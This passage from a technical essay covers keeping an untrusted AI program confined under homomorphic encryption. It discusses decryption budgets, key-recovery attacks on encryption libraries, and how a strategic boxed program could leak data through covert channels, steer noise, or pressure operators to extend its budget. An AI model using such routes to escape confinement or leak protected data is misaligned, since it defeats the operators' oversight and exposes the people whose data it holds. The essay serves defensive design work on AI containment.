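Once the builders know what has leaked, they can estimate how much easier the best known attacks have become. *LWE with Side Information* (Dachman-Soled, Ducas and colleagues) provides a software tool for this that accepts four kinds of "hint". For the toy key (3, 5), "the first entry is 3" is a perfect hint, "the first entry is odd" is a modular hint, and "the first entry is 4, give or take 1" is an approximate hint. The fourth kind, a short-vector hint, describes the lattice rather than the key and lets the attacker discard equations that don't help.

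A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the attacker searches for the one point that encodes the key and the noise. The tool represents what the attacker knows as an ellipsoid around the likely position of that point. A perfect hint reduces the lattice's dimension by one, a modular hint removes most of the grid points, and an approximate hint flattens the ellipsoid in one direction. The tool then stretches the ellipsoid into a sphere and estimates how much computation a standard lattice attack on the result would need.

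Dachman-Soled and colleagues applied the tool to Frodo, another lattice scheme, using other researchers' physical measurements of a device handling the key. Those researchers had concluded that the measurements would not lead to a meaningful attack with ordinary search methods. The tool measures difficulty by the block size a lattice attack needs, which the measurements reduced from 448 to 29. An attack at that size should be well within reach, although Dachman-Soled and colleagues did not carry it out.

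The same tool can process decryption failures, since a wrong result is an approximate hint that the noise was large. A key holder could enter every error observed so far and check whether the key is still safe against known attacks. The result is an upper estimate, because a better attack or an unnoticed leak would make the real security lower. The guessing bound gives a lower limit, so after 32 rounds of the yes/no/refuse box, the real security lies between 77 bits and the tool's estimate.

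### Limiting the rate

A *rate limit* restricts how often the key holder decrypts, but not the total number of decryptions. A transcript reaches 128 bits in 5.3 days at one bit an hour, and in just over four months at one bit a day. Someone who has copied the ciphertexts can wait that long, and so can a program that plans its answers over many rounds. A rate limit without an end date therefore only determines when the guarantee runs out.

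The delay is useful if people use it to examine each answer and the evaluator's log before allowing the next round. They can also mix in test questions whose answers they already know, because a wrong result may indicate excessive noise or tampering. With enough warning, they can change the key before an attacker has collected enough answers. At ten answers a day, the attack on Kyber768 would take 44 days to lower the security from 182 bits to 128, compared with 44 seconds if an automatic system gave ten answers a second.

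In 1973, Butler Lampson described the *confinement problem*, which is how to stop a program from leaking the confidential data it processes. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports that Lampson suspected it might be impossible to close every hidden channel in even a moderately complicated system, and suggested reducing the capacity of the remaining channels as far as possible while keeping the system useful. American criteria for secure computers in the 1980s treated hidden channels below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. That limit is reasonable for a large archive, which would take years to leak at that rate, but not for a 128-bit key, which could leak in about two minutes.

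A rate limit combined with a fixed schedule for changing keys amounts to a budget. If the key holder decrypts one bit an hour and changes keys every two days, at most 48 bits can leak about any one key. If a key change fails or is postponed, the total can rise past 48, so the key holder still needs a hard limit on it.

### Keeping the count

The device that has the key should also keep the count of decryptions and refuse to decrypt when the budget is used up. If it stores the count in an ordinary file, anyone who can restore an old backup can reset the budget. Some security chips contain counters that can only go up, which prevents this.

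The decryption device should record each release before it uses the key, even though a crash between the two steps then wastes part of the budget. If it decrypted first, someone could cut the power before it updated the count and get an uncounted release. The device also has to handle requests one at a time. Otherwise, it may approve two simultaneous requests when only one release is left.

Copies of the key create a similar problem. If operators run ten copies of the box under one key and give each a budget of 50 bits, the observer may collect 500 bits about that key. A backup device that contains the key and its own counter can add to the leak in the same way, so all copies and backups need to draw on one shared budget.

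When several people hold shares of the key, separate counters can allow more releases than intended. Suppose any three of five holders can decrypt, and each agrees to take part 60 times. Together they can take part 300 times, and each release uses three of these, so different groups could produce 100 releases. To guarantee a total of at most 60, each holder must stop after 36. They could instead check a common record before each decryption, but then the safety of the budget depends on that record.

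Stopping when the budget runs out may be the hardest rule to enforce. By then, the operators may have spent months on the project and be one answer away from a result. The program can increase the pressure to continue by giving useful partial answers early and leaving the most valuable one until last. The operators might also stop counting some outputs, for example by calling them status messages. If the device erases the key at the limit, nobody can extend the budget under pressure, but the operators also lose access to the program's encrypted memory unless they have arranged a safe way to continue under another key.

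Another reason to set the budget before the first round is that, in an approximate scheme, the number of releases affects how much noise the key holder must add to each one. Extending the budget later can therefore weaken the protection of results already published.

### When one bit is enough

A budget limits how much the program can communicate. Schroeder de Witt argues that this may not limit the harm if the program is strategic, meaning it can reason about which information would have the greatest effect.

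His argument starts from Lampson's example of a service program that receives a customer's confidential data and then sends a bill to the service's owner. The program can hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. There is no reason to expect ordinary flawed software to leak the most damaging part, but a strategic program can pick out one damaging fact, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. Because the program and the owner both know which facts matter, the owner can work out which one the program would choose. The bill then only has to encode the fact's value, which takes one bit for a yes/no fact.

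Schroeder de Witt considers the objection that this is just data compression. He accepts that a shared understanding works like a codebook and that traditional limits on leakage already allow for any code, but argues that strategic parties use the code for whatever does the most damage. He also acknowledges that the field of quantitative information flow already measures leaks by their value to an attacker, though it usually takes those values as given instead of letting the communicating parties choose what to leak.

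According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on bits supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of three things is true:

- the sender is not strategic;
- the sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact;
- the channel carries less information than the most harmful fact requires.

For the secret key, builders can rely on the last condition. A long random key has no short summary that would let an observer decrypt anything. Even the most useful single bit about the key at most doubles the observer's chance of finding it. The guessing argument holds even if the program and observer have agreed on the best possible code, so strategic behaviour cannot reduce the guarantee below λ − L.

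A decryption budget that protects the key may not protect the encrypted data. Suppose a hospital uses a box to schedule appointments, and the program inside can read the patients' encrypted records. After 32 rounds with three possible outcomes each, the key retains at least 77 bits of security, but the 50.7 bits in the transcript are enough to reveal whether each of 50 patients has a particular diagnosis. A smaller budget would expose fewer patients, but even one bit could reveal whether one patient has the diagnosis.

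The receiver still has to interpret the answers correctly. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models settled on the same conventions without communicating, along with preliminary evidence that this depends on shared material, repeated contact and common knowledge. Another copy of the program outside the box would have much of that knowledge from its training, and feedback between rounds would add repeated contact. He reports no experiment in which such a leak caused measurable harm, so his argument shows that a limit on bits does not rule out these leaks, but not how often they would happen.

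He suggests controlling incentives and shared knowledge instead of relying only on channel capacity, but admits it is unclear what tools could do this. The operators of a box have some control because they supply its data. A scheduling program that receives appointment lengths and no diagnoses has no diagnosis to reveal. Withholding data doesn't help when the answer itself decides something irreversible. The program can then cause harm with just the one bit the operators asked for, and no useful budget can be smaller than that.

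## Worst-case noise bounds and decryption errors

A decryption budget counts every released bit as one that could help an observer find the key. With an exact scheme, correct releases don't help, however many there are, so builders can try to keep the noise in every result below the rounding limit, Δ/2. Noise beyond the limit makes the answer wrong. Whether a given ciphertext has that much noise depends on the key, so a wrong answer rules out some candidate keys, as in the earlier toy example.

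An observer can learn even more from how much computation a ciphertext undergoes before it decrypts incorrectly. Suppose an encryption of 0 has noise 3 in the toy scheme, where the limit is 12. Three copies add up to noise 9, and the sum still decrypts to 0. A fourth copy raises the noise to 12, and the sum decrypts to 1 if the key holder rounds up. With noise 2 the error would first appear at six copies, and with noise 1 at twelve. An observer who finds where the error first appears learns the size of the noise, which leads to an exact equation about the key, as in an approximate scheme. Larger noise values leave some doubt, since noise 4 and noise 5 both first cause an error at three copies.

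### Attacks on software libraries

Checri and colleagues used this effect to recover keys from ordinary implementations of exact schemes. Their attacker chooses additions and sees decrypted results but never tampers with a ciphertext, so it obeys the rules of IND-CPA-D. They attacked Microsoft's library SEAL, the open-source libraries OpenFHE and Lattigo, and TFHElib, the original implementation of TFHE. These are some of their results:

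| Library and scheme | Nominal security | Key entries | Ciphertexts | Decryptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFHElib, TFHE | 128 bits | 700 | 3,678 | 146,072 | 0.2 s |
| SEAL, BGV | 227 bits | 4,096 | 8,183 | 661,647 | 52 s |
| SEAL, BFV | 227 bits | 4,096 | 7,393 | 664,138 | 1 min 20 s |
| Lattigo, BFV | 217 bits | 4,096 | 7,983 | 326,947 | 1 min 25 s |
| OpenFHE, BGV | 128 bits | 8,192 | 16,405 | 1,690,360 | 18 min 30 s |
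| OpenFHE, BFV | 256 bits | 16,384 | 32,700 | 6,630,736 | 75 min 30 s |

The attack reportedly takes less than an hour on an average laptop in typical cases, with a few thousand ciphertexts and up to around a million evaluations or decryptions. The largest parameter sets took more. A higher nominal security level only slowed the attack, because that level measures how hard it is to solve equations whose noise is unknown.

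At one release an hour, 146,072 decryptions would take almost 17 years. But a different attack, by Cheon and colleagues, needs only one or a few decryptions. They targeted BFV in OpenFHE with settings that pack 4,096 numbers into each ciphertext. Doubling a ciphertext 44 times moved its noise into the place reserved for the message, so a single decryption returned the noise at all 4,096 positions. A decryption error was practically certain, although an average-case estimate had put its chance at about 2 to the power of minus 190 million.

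Such a message can hold about 65,000 bits. If the circuit reduces every answer to one bit before decryption, an attacker would need thousands of releases to learn that much.

TFHE bootstraps after every gate, so its errors arise mainly during bootstrapping. In the first step, called *modulus switching*, the evaluator converts the ciphertext to a much smaller modulus and has to round every number in the list a. These rounding errors are public, and each one affects the result only if the key bit at its position is 1. When bootstrapping fails, the rounding errors at positions where the key bit is 1 tend to have the same sign, while those at other positions don't. Averaging the rounding errors at each position over many failures therefore reveals which key bits are 1.

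Cheon and colleagues tested this attack on TFHE-rs with settings changed so that about 1% of bootstrappings failed, while keeping the nominal security at 128 bits. After a million trials, they had 597 of the 600 key bits right. They also simulated failures for the default settings of the time, and fewer than 256 failures were enough to recover all 722 key bits.

Real failures were too rare for a direct test. Cheon and colleagues estimate that producing one at a failure rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ would take around 300 years on a single processor thread, or about a year on specialized hardware. But running a boxed AI already requires the evaluator to perform bootstrappings. At the same failure rate, a program that performs 2⁴⁸ of them over its lifetime would produce about 256 failures, even if it wasn't designed to cause them.

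The observer would still need to learn which bootstrappings failed. The program could help by computing values twice and reporting where they differ. Identifying one bootstrapping among 2⁴⁸ takes 48 bits, so 256 reports would take 12,288 bits, far more than a sensible decryption budget allows. A few reports would fit within the budget, and Cheon and colleagues point out that even one failure gives some information about each key bit.

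### Typical noise and the largest possible noise

Cheon and colleagues attribute the attack on BFV to average-case noise estimates, which assume that the noise in different ciphertexts is independent. According to an answer in the OpenFHE forum thread *2024/116 and 2024/127 Attacks*, however, OpenFHE already uses worst-case estimates for additions, and the problem is that users can't describe their circuits precisely enough. The library's setting for the number of additions assumes that all of them combine separate inputs at one level. Someone who doubles a ciphertext n times should therefore enter 2ⁿ, not n. For 44 doublings, that is about 17.6 trillion.

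For a box, either explanation means that the noise estimate was for a different computation from the one that ran, and that nothing prevented the decryption.

The wiring of a single gate can also greatly change its failure rate. A TFHE gate adds its two input ciphertexts and bootstraps the sum. With the noise levels that Cheon and colleagues measured for TFHE-rs, the calculated failure rate is about 2⁻⁶¹ if the inputs have independent noise, but about 2⁻⁴⁴, more than 100,000 times higher, if both inputs are the same ciphertext.

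A worst-case bound assumes that errors never cancel. Cheon and colleagues note that such bounds are rigorous but lead to large parameters. *Leveled homomorphic encryption schemes for homomorphic encryption standard*, however, modifies encryption in BFV, BGV and CKKS to control the noise better, and derives worst-case bounds that give parameter sizes comparable to those from average-case estimates. These results are for circuits of limited depth, so an AI program that runs for a long time also needs a bound on the noise that remains after bootstrapping.

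### Setting a bound for an interpreter

Suppose each step of an interpreter looks up two values in a memory of 1,024 cells, adds them and bootstraps the sum. Every cell holds the output of an earlier bootstrapping, with noise of at most 1,000. A lookup uses encrypted selectors, as in the earlier example, and each of its 1,024 multiplications contributes at most 10 to the noise.

The builders track the largest possible noise through the circuit. One lookup has noise of at most 1,000 + 1,024 × 10 = 11,240, and the sum of two lookups has at most 22,480. They choose a message spacing of Δ = 65,536, which sets the rounding limit at Δ/2 = 32,768. The noise is always below this limit, so the result will round correctly whatever data the program chooses.

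An average-case estimate would assume that the 2,048 small multiplication errors partly cancel. If they are independent and spread evenly between −10 and 10, their sum has a standard deviation of about 261. The builders might then choose Δ = 8,192, which gives a limit of 4,096. Even if the two cells contribute their full 2,000, the margin is eight standard deviations and the failure rate is about 2⁻⁵⁰. The smaller spacing saves three bits of the modulus. But if the program found a way to make the errors add up instead of cancelling, the noise could be more than five times the limit.

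The worst-case bound holds only if exactly one selector in each lookup is 1. If the program could set all of them to 1, a single lookup could have noise of 1,034,240. The interpreter must therefore calculate the selectors from the address and never accept them from the program.

The bound also assumes a strict maximum for the noise of every starting ciphertext and every bootstrapping, but encryption often draws its noise from a bell curve, which has no maximum. The builders can discard values beyond a cutoff and draw again, or include the small chance of exceeding the assumed maximum in their calculation.

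Finally, the key holder has to refuse any circuit whose worst-case noise exceeds the limit. They can enforce this by checking the log or proof that comes with each result. For example, adding a third lookup before bootstrapping could bring the noise to 33,720, just over the limit, so that circuit needs either a larger Δ or an extra bootstrapping.

### The cost of a larger margin

Checri and colleagues measured the overhead of reducing the chance of a decryption error to 2⁻¹²⁸ for BFV in OpenFHE. For a computation with four successive multiplications, the modulus grew from 240 to 289 bits. This enlarges a ciphertext from about 1.0 to 1.2 megabytes, and each multiplication took 33.4 milliseconds instead of 24.6. For eight successive multiplications, the modulus grew from 360 to 516 bits, and keeping the same security level required polynomials twice as long. This enlarges a ciphertext from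 about 1.5 to 4.2 megabytes, and each multiplication took 3.4 times as long.

These figures are cautious because Checri and colleagues calculated them with Chebyshev's inequality, which applies to any distribution with a known standard deviation. For a failure chance of 2⁻¹²⁸, the inequality requires a margin of 2⁶⁴ standard deviations, whereas a bell curve requires only about 13. Builders who can show that the noise follows a bell curve could therefore use a modulus about 60 bits shorter. Neither calculation is safe if the program can increase the standard deviation by choosing its data.

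Checri and colleagues found that lowering the failure rate of TFHE bootstrapping from 2⁻⁸⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁸ increased its running time from 40 to 60 milliseconds. An encrypted AI program spends much of its time on bootstrapping, so it could take up to 50% longer to run.

### Failure rates over many releases

Builders who cannot rule out errors can still limit the chance that any occur. By the *union bound*, the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their individual chances, even if the events influence one another. Suppose the chance of a wrong release is at most 2⁻⁴⁰ and the box makes 2²⁰ releases, about one a minute for two years. The chance of any error is at most 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If the chance per release is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, the chance of any error is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁸.

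The error probability for each release must account for errors anywhere in the computation behind it. If each release depends on 2³⁰ bootstrappings, each with a failure rate of 2⁻¹²⁸, its chance of error is up to 2⁻⁹⁸, and the total chance of error over 2²⁰ releases is up to 2⁻⁷⁸. Keeping that total at 2⁻¹⁰⁸ would require a failure rate of 2⁻¹⁵⁸ per bootstrapping.

An error rate such as one in a million boxes is unreliable if the program can steer the noise, because even a rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ often describes only typical data. If the program finds data that causes a decryption error once in a thousand times, it can use that data in every round, and the observer can expect about a thousand wrong answers in 2²⁰ releases.

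The program might use trial and error to find data that causes decryption failures, because it can detect a failure inside the encrypted computation and reuse the data that caused it. At a failure rate of 2⁻⁴⁰, it needs about 2⁴⁰ attempts to find one failure, and a very large computation could include that many. At 2⁻¹²⁸, a blind search would be infeasible, provided that this rate applies to all the data the program can choose.

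### Making bootstrapping fail less often

Bernard and colleagues reduce failures without larger parameters. They focus on modulus switching, the largest source of error in TFHE bootstrapping, and call the noise it adds *drift*. The rounding errors that cause drift are public, so the evaluator can check in advance for ones that risk a failure. If a ciphertext fails the check, the evaluator adds encryptions of zero until it passes. Each one leaves the message unchanged but produces new rounding errors.

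In one version, the check estimates how large the drift would be for a randomly chosen key. For TFHE-rs settings with a failure rate of 2⁻⁶⁴, an average of about 50 tries reduced the calculated rate to about 2⁻¹²⁸. For the older settings with a rate of 2⁻⁴⁰, it fell to about 2⁻⁷⁹. Modulus switching takes only 1/150,000 as long as the main part of bootstrapping, so even 50 repetitions add roughly 0.03% to the running time, and the scheme's parameters stay the same.

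A stricter version assumes the worst possible key and guarantees that the drift stays below a fixed limit. In an experiment with a 64-bit modulus, meeting this limit took about 680 tries on average. The limit was less than a quarter of the worst-case drift without the check. If we ignore other noise, that is enough to fit 16 different messages into a ciphertext instead of four.

The calculated rate of 2⁻¹²⁸ assumes that the drift follows a bell curve even at extreme values. Bernard and colleagues checked the curve against 65,536 random keys for each of several ciphertexts and found a good fit, but that sample is far too small to show events this rare. Ballandras, Orfila and Tap (2026), in *Concrete Estimation of Correctness and IND-CPA-D Security for FHE*, tested such small probabilities with a method called importance splitting. The simulation collects cases where the noise exceeds a modest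 level, continues from these to a higher level, and multiplies the probabilities of each stage, so it doesn't have to wait for noise above the limit to occur by chance. They found that the usual bell-curve model doesn't understate the failure rate of TFHE bootstrapping. Their preprint comes from Zama, which develops TFHE-rs, so independent replication would be useful.

Bernard and colleagues exclude attacks in which someone multiplies a ciphertext by a large number until the noise overflows. They expect the circuit to bootstrap often enough to prevent this, which a fixed interpreter can guarantee.

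An outsider who encrypts their own questions can discard encryptions until they have k ciphertexts whose noise has the same sign, which takes only about 2k attempts. The noise then adds up instead of partly cancelling. Deriving the random numbers from a hash function doesn't help, because the outsider can keep trying new inputs to the hash, but re-randomizing every question before the computation begins does help.

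*IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping* (Liu, Wang and Fisch, 2025) describes the attack that works despite a negligible failure rate. The attack targets a method that loosens some of the usual requirements on bootstrapping. This method is orders of magnitude faster and can also evaluate a function without extra computation, which would make it attractive for an encrypted AI. The attack recovered the key within ten minutes for every existing version of the method, and within one minute for some.

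This is consistent with the equivalence between IND-CPA and IND-CPA-D, which requires every decrypted result to be correct, not only those covered by the bootstrapping method's guarantee. Liu and colleagues present their repair, a new modulus-switching procedure, as a defence against all existing attacks based on modulus-switching errors. Builders who want the faster method should use the repaired version and check that the definition of "failure" covers every input their program can produce.

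### Checking the noise at run time

HElib was the only library in Checri and colleagues' tests that withstood the attack. It keeps a running estimate of the noise in each ciphertext and refuses to decrypt if the estimate is too high. The estimate depends on the operations performed, so anyone who knows the circuit can predict when HElib will refuse. Checri and colleagues warn that an attacker might still be able to narrow down the noise, because HElib's margin of safety doesn't increase with the security level.

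With a fixed circuit, this kind of check gives the same result in every round, so the builders can do it once, before the first round. If they allow several circuits, the key holder should recalculate the estimate from the log, because a dishonest evaluator could attach a false one.

The key holder can also measure the actual noise by comparing the value before rounding with the nearest multiple of Δ. In the toy scheme, they might refuse to release any result more than 6 away from that multiple. This catches many results that are close to failing, but it misses larger errors. For example, a result with noise 22 passes the check because it is only 2 away from the next message.

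A visible refusal also reveals that the distance was greater than 6, and a release reveals that it was at most 6. The observer no longer has to wait for wrong answers at 12, because refusals provide the same kind of information at 6. A bound set in advance avoids this leak because the decision to decrypt doesn't depend on the noise in a particular ciphertext.

In *vr2FHE*, Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues recovered complete keys for TFHE and the related scheme FHEW from a client's requests to repeat a computation. In their example, an encrypted database returns some rows and a count, and the client's software repeats the query if the count is wrong. Clients who pay only for correct results have another reason to report errors.

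One attack needs at most one complaint per key bit. During decryption, the client multiplies each number in the random list a by a key bit. The server changes one of these numbers. If the key bit is 0, the change has no effect and the client accepts the result. If it is 1, the result is wrong and the client complains. Almost half of the key bits leak without any complaint, so hiding complaints is not enough if the observer can still recognize acceptance.

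Emura (2021), in *On the Security of Keyed-Homomorphic PKE*, describes a *ciphertext validity attack*, which gives the attacker even less information. The attacker learns only whether decryption would refuse a ciphertext. Emura recounts how Loftus and colleagues used such answers to decrypt a message in a scheme they had proved secure under IND-CCA1. Their proof covered an attacker who could request decryptions before receiving the encrypted message, but not one who could still learn of refusals afterwards.

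Admission control blocks altered ciphertexts, but Stehlé, one of Cheon's co-authors, points out that an honest computation can also produce a result "weird" enough for a client to request a rerun.

### What to do after a failed check

A key holder who measures the noise should stop the series if it exceeds the worst-case bound, rather than reject that result and continue. If the bound is right, this should almost never happen. When it does, the likely causes are a mistake in the bound, a software error or tampering. Repeating the round would give an observer another chance to learn from the same problem.

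When a check fails, the decryption device can release the standard "no answer" at the usual time, then do the same in every remaining round under that key. Observers can't distinguish the failure from a refusal by the program, at least at first. Even if they eventually work out when it happened, they learn at most about 5.9 bits over 60 rounds, because the first failure can occur in any round or not at all, which makes 61 possibilities. If the device reported each check separately, the results could carry up to 60 bits.

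Publishing in batches reduces this further. Suppose the operators divide the 60 rounds into ten batches. If any check in a batch fails, the device replaces every answer in that batch and all later batches with "no answer". There are now 11 possibilities, or about 3.5 bits. However, the operators can lose several good answers to one failure, and anyone who can cause a failure can shut down the series.

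Rerunning a round only when it fails would reveal the failure to observers. Operators who need protection against occasional failures can instead run every round twice from the beginning, with fresh encryptions each time, so that observers always see two runs. The key holder measures the noise in both results and releases one that passes. If failures are independent, a failure rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ per run becomes a 2⁻⁸⁰ chance that both runs fail, for twice the computation. However, a program that can steer the noise may make both runs fail, so the operators still need a worst-case bound.

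Chaturvedi and colleagues propose another way to avoid repeated requests. Their client verifies each result with a tree of cryptographic hashes, then repairs the answer locally or asks for a new computation, depending on what has changed. They argue that the remaining requests reveal nothing an attacker can use. For a box, local repair is safer than a rerun if the published answer and its timing stay the same.

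Someone will have to investigate the failure before the operators start another series, and they would naturally want a log of the measured noise. But anyone who also has copies of the ciphertexts and the correct messages can use this log to derive exact equations about the key. The key holder should therefore protect the log as carefully as the key itself, or record only that the check failed.

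## Adding noise to approximate results before release

A reliable noise bound is enough to stop correct answers from leaking the key in an exact scheme, but not in an approximate scheme such as CKKS, where every decrypted result still contains its noise. The key holder can hide this noise by adding much larger random noise to each result before publishing it, a technique called *noise flooding*. The amount to add depends on the largest noise the computation can produce and on the number of releases.

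### The attack on CKKS libraries

Two unrounded releases were enough to recover the toy key. Li and Micciancio tried the same attack on HEAAN, RNS-HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib, using keys with 65,536 entries and settings commonly estimated to give well over 256 bits of security. The encrypted computations were common in machine learning, such as the variance of 32,768 numbers or an approximation of the logistic function. They ran each setting 100 times against the main libraries and in most settings recovered the key every time. Each run took between a few seconds and a minute, most of it spent generating keys and computing the result.

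An observer usually needs only one result to recover the key, s, because the equations about the key combine into a single product of polynomials, a · s, which the observer can divide by a. This division almost always works if the modulus is a large prime or a product of large primes. HEAAN's modulus is a power of two, so some polynomials have no inverse and the observer may have to combine several results.

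The few failures came from small rounding errors in the software. CKKS converts the decrypted polynomial into a list of ordinary numbers, and the observer has to reverse this conversion exactly. With very large values, the rounding errors prevented this. More accurate software therefore made the attack easier, and when Li and Micciancio corrected a rounding error in RNS-HEAAN, their success rate went up.

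Greater accuracy doesn't protect the key in theory either, because the noise cancels whatever its size. If the noise in the first toy ciphertext had been −1 instead of −3, b would have been 88 and the release 23, and the difference would still be 65. Every answer leaks in an approximate scheme, whereas in an exact scheme only wrong answers leak, and better accuracy makes those rarer.

Publishing fewer digits helps with most answers, but it fails on ties, just as rounding a verdict of 0.5 does. If the key holder publishes four decimal places, a result that should be exactly 0.73105 becomes 0.7310 or 0.7311, depending on the sign of the noise. Ordinary data rarely produces a tie, but an untrusted program could produce one in every round.

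### How flooding works

To flood a result, the key holder decrypts it to m + e, where m is the correct message and e the noise. They draw a random number g from a bell curve with standard deviation σ and publish m + e + g. In the toy case, the observer would then get 10x + 7y = 65 − g, which is a noisy equation again. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the first round, the builders find t, the largest noise that the circuit can leave in a result. They need a worst-case bound, as for exact schemes.
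2. They fix q, the number of releases under one key.
3. They calculate σ from t, q and a security parameter κ.
4. In each round, the key holder draws a new g, publishes only the sum and erases everything else.

We find σ by comparing the real release with an ideal one, m + g, which doesn't contain e. An observer who knows m can produce an ideal release without the key, so the ideal release reveals nothing about the key. The real release comes from the same bell curve shifted by e.

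The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how easily someone can distinguish samples from two distributions. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probabilities under the two distributions, and it is zero if they are identical. For the release m + e + g, this logarithm is ((e + g)² − g²)/(2σ²) = (e² + 2eg)/(2σ²). The term with g averages to zero, so the divergence is e²/(2σ²), which is at most t²/(2σ²).

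Over q releases the divergences add up to at most q · t²/(2σ²). This holds even if people choose each question after seeing earlier answers, because the noise is at most t in every round regardless of what came before. To keep the total below 2^(−κ), the key holder needs

σ ≥ t · √(q · 2^(κ−1)).

For 1,024 releases and κ = 64, σ must be at least 2^36.5 (about 97 billion) times t. The result then loses about 36.5 bits of precision, on top of the bits already lost to its own noise. The toy scheme's modulus is too small for this. Its noise can reach 11, so even a single release with κ = 10 would need σ to be about 249, more than twice the modulus.

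Additional releases require little extra precision by comparison. Quadrupling the number of releases, q, doubles σ, which takes one more bit. The formula contains a square root because, if the key holder decrypts the same result q times with new noise each time, an observer can average the outputs and reduce the added noise by a factor of √q. Reducing it from 2^36.5 · t to t would take 2^73 releases.

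Exceeding the planned number of releases also weakens the protection only gradually. If a key holder who planned 1,024 releases makes 4,096 with the same σ, the bound on the total divergence rises from 2^(−64) to 2^(−62). Underestimating t is more serious, because the divergence grows with the square of t. If the real noise is 1,000 times the supposed maximum, the bound rises by a factor of a million.

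### What the security parameter means

If the divergence is 2^(−64), Pinsker's inequality implies that the releases can add at most 2^(−32.5), about one in six billion, to an attacker's advantage in the IND-CPA-D game. This limit holds however much computing power the attacker has, and it does not mean that an attack takes 2^64 operations. The limit on recovering the whole key is tighter, because a small divergence restricts how much more likely a very unlikely event can become. If an attacker's chance of finding the key would be 2^(−100) without the releases, it is at most about 2^(−68) with them.

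The first proof that flooding makes CKKS secure in this game comes from Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*. Their formula is

σ = t · √(24 · q · n) · 2^(s/2),

where s has the role of κ and n is the number of coefficients in the polynomials. For 1,024 releases, s = 64 and n = 2^15, it gives 46.79 bits instead of 36.5. Of the extra bits, 7.5 come from the factor n, because one ciphertext contains up to 32,768 noise values and their divergences add up. The remaining 2.8 bits are a safety margin for losses in the proof.

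Li and colleagues measure security with two numbers, c and s. An attack must either take at least 2^c operations per unit of advantage or have an advantage of at most 2^(−s). They use the square of the ordinary advantage, so s = 64 corresponds to an ordinary advantage of 2^(−32). They argue that s can be lower than the usual 128 bits, because faster computers and better algorithms don't help against the added noise. But each new key gives an attacker another chance, so people who use many keys should choose a larger s.

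This table shows how many bits of noise their formula requires for n = 2^15:

| Statistical security s | 1 release | 1,024 releases | 32,768 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25.79 | 30.79 | 33.29 |
| 64 | 41.79 | 46.79 | 49.29 |
| 80 | 49.79 | 54.79 | 57.29 |
| 128 | 73.79 | 78.79 | 81.29 |

Whether an application can tolerate the added noise depends on the precision it needs. If a library calculates with 64 bits and the answer needs 32, the existing noise and the flooding must both fit in the other 32, which limits s to at most about 32. An answer that needs only 16 bits allows s to be about 64. Calculating with 128 bits removes the problem but is about four times slower, according to a reply in the OpenFHE forum thread *Appropriate error parameters for the noise flooding*.

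Much smaller noise cannot give the same guarantee. Li and colleagues show that CKKS needs at least about s/4 bits of added noise, compared with about s/2 in their proof, and leave open which figure is closer to the true minimum. An abstract published by the IACR (2024), an international association of cryptologists, describes an intermediate amount of noise. For q releases, the variance of the added noise is q times that of the circuit's own noise, which removes about five bits of precision when q is 1,024. The best attack the researchers found reduced security by at most several bits. However, this amount may not be provably secure, and it is based on the circuit's typical noise, which an untrusted program may be able to exceed.

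### When the amount of added noise reveals the data

PALISADE's first countermeasure came out in version 1.10.6, before Li and Micciancio's attack became public. The software accepted only real numbers as inputs, so the imaginary part of each decrypted number was entirely noise. The software measured this noise and added random noise of a similar size. Li tested the new version and found that the original attack no longer worked.

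Li and colleagues later showed that this method still fails the IND-CPA-D game. They computed x² − y, first with x = 0 and y = 0, then with x = 100 and y = 10,000. The correct answer is 0 both times, but the larger numbers produce more noise, so PALISADE also added more. In one setting, the published results were typically around 0.00000002 in the first case and 0.000003 in the second. An observer could tell from a single result which inputs the computation had used.

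A program could get around a fixed answer format by sending a message through the amount of noise in its results. It would choose large or small intermediate values to vary the noise, while the checker would see a 0 every time. If the builders fix σ, which sets the size of the added noise, before the first round and base it on the worst case, the key holder adds the same amount whatever the program does, and this hides the differences in the original noise.

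### Keys recovered in spite of flooding

The proof requires t to be a true maximum. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues recovered keys from OpenFHE, a library that had adopted the flooding method of Li and colleagues but calculated σ from a smaller, average-case estimate of the noise (*Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, USENIX Security 2024). They stayed within the rules of the IND-CPA-D game.

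Doubling a fresh encryption of zero 57 times multiplied its noise by 2^57. The library's estimate of that noise grew only by a factor of about 2^28.5, as it would if the ciphertexts being added were independent. With 30 bits of statistical security, the flooding noise was about 2^17 times this estimate, so it was thousands of times smaller than the noise it was supposed to hide.

The attacker then divided the published result by 2^57. This reduced the flooding noise to a standard deviation of about 0.1, so rounding to the nearest whole number gave the original noise of the fresh ciphertext. Subtracting that noise from b left exact equations for all 16,384 entries of the key. The attack needed one release and succeeded in all 100 trials. Preparing the ciphertext and having it decrypted took 2.7 seconds, and computing the key took about a minute.

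In a second experiment, the user measured the noise for a sum of 15 ciphertexts, and the attacker then summed 2^45 copies of a single ciphertext. One released result again revealed the key.

A higher security parameter κ would not have stopped the attack. After j doublings, the real noise exceeds the average-case estimate by a factor of 2^(j/2), and the divergence grows by the square of that, 2^j. Each doubling cancels one bit of κ, so an attacker facing κ = 64 instead of 30 needs 34 more doublings. The number of doublings is limited only by how much noise the ciphertext can hold.

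The assumption that the noise in different ciphertexts is independent failed here, as it did in the attacks on exact schemes. Alexandru and colleagues blamed a mismatch between the declared circuit and the one that ran, but Guo and colleagues say their first experiment used the same function for both and only the inputs differed.

This disagreement matters for a box with an interpreter, where the program's encrypted addresses determine whether an addition combines two independent values or two copies of the same value. If adding copies counts as a different circuit, the program can change the circuit without the evaluator or an auditor noticing. The builders therefore have to assume that any addition might involve copies.

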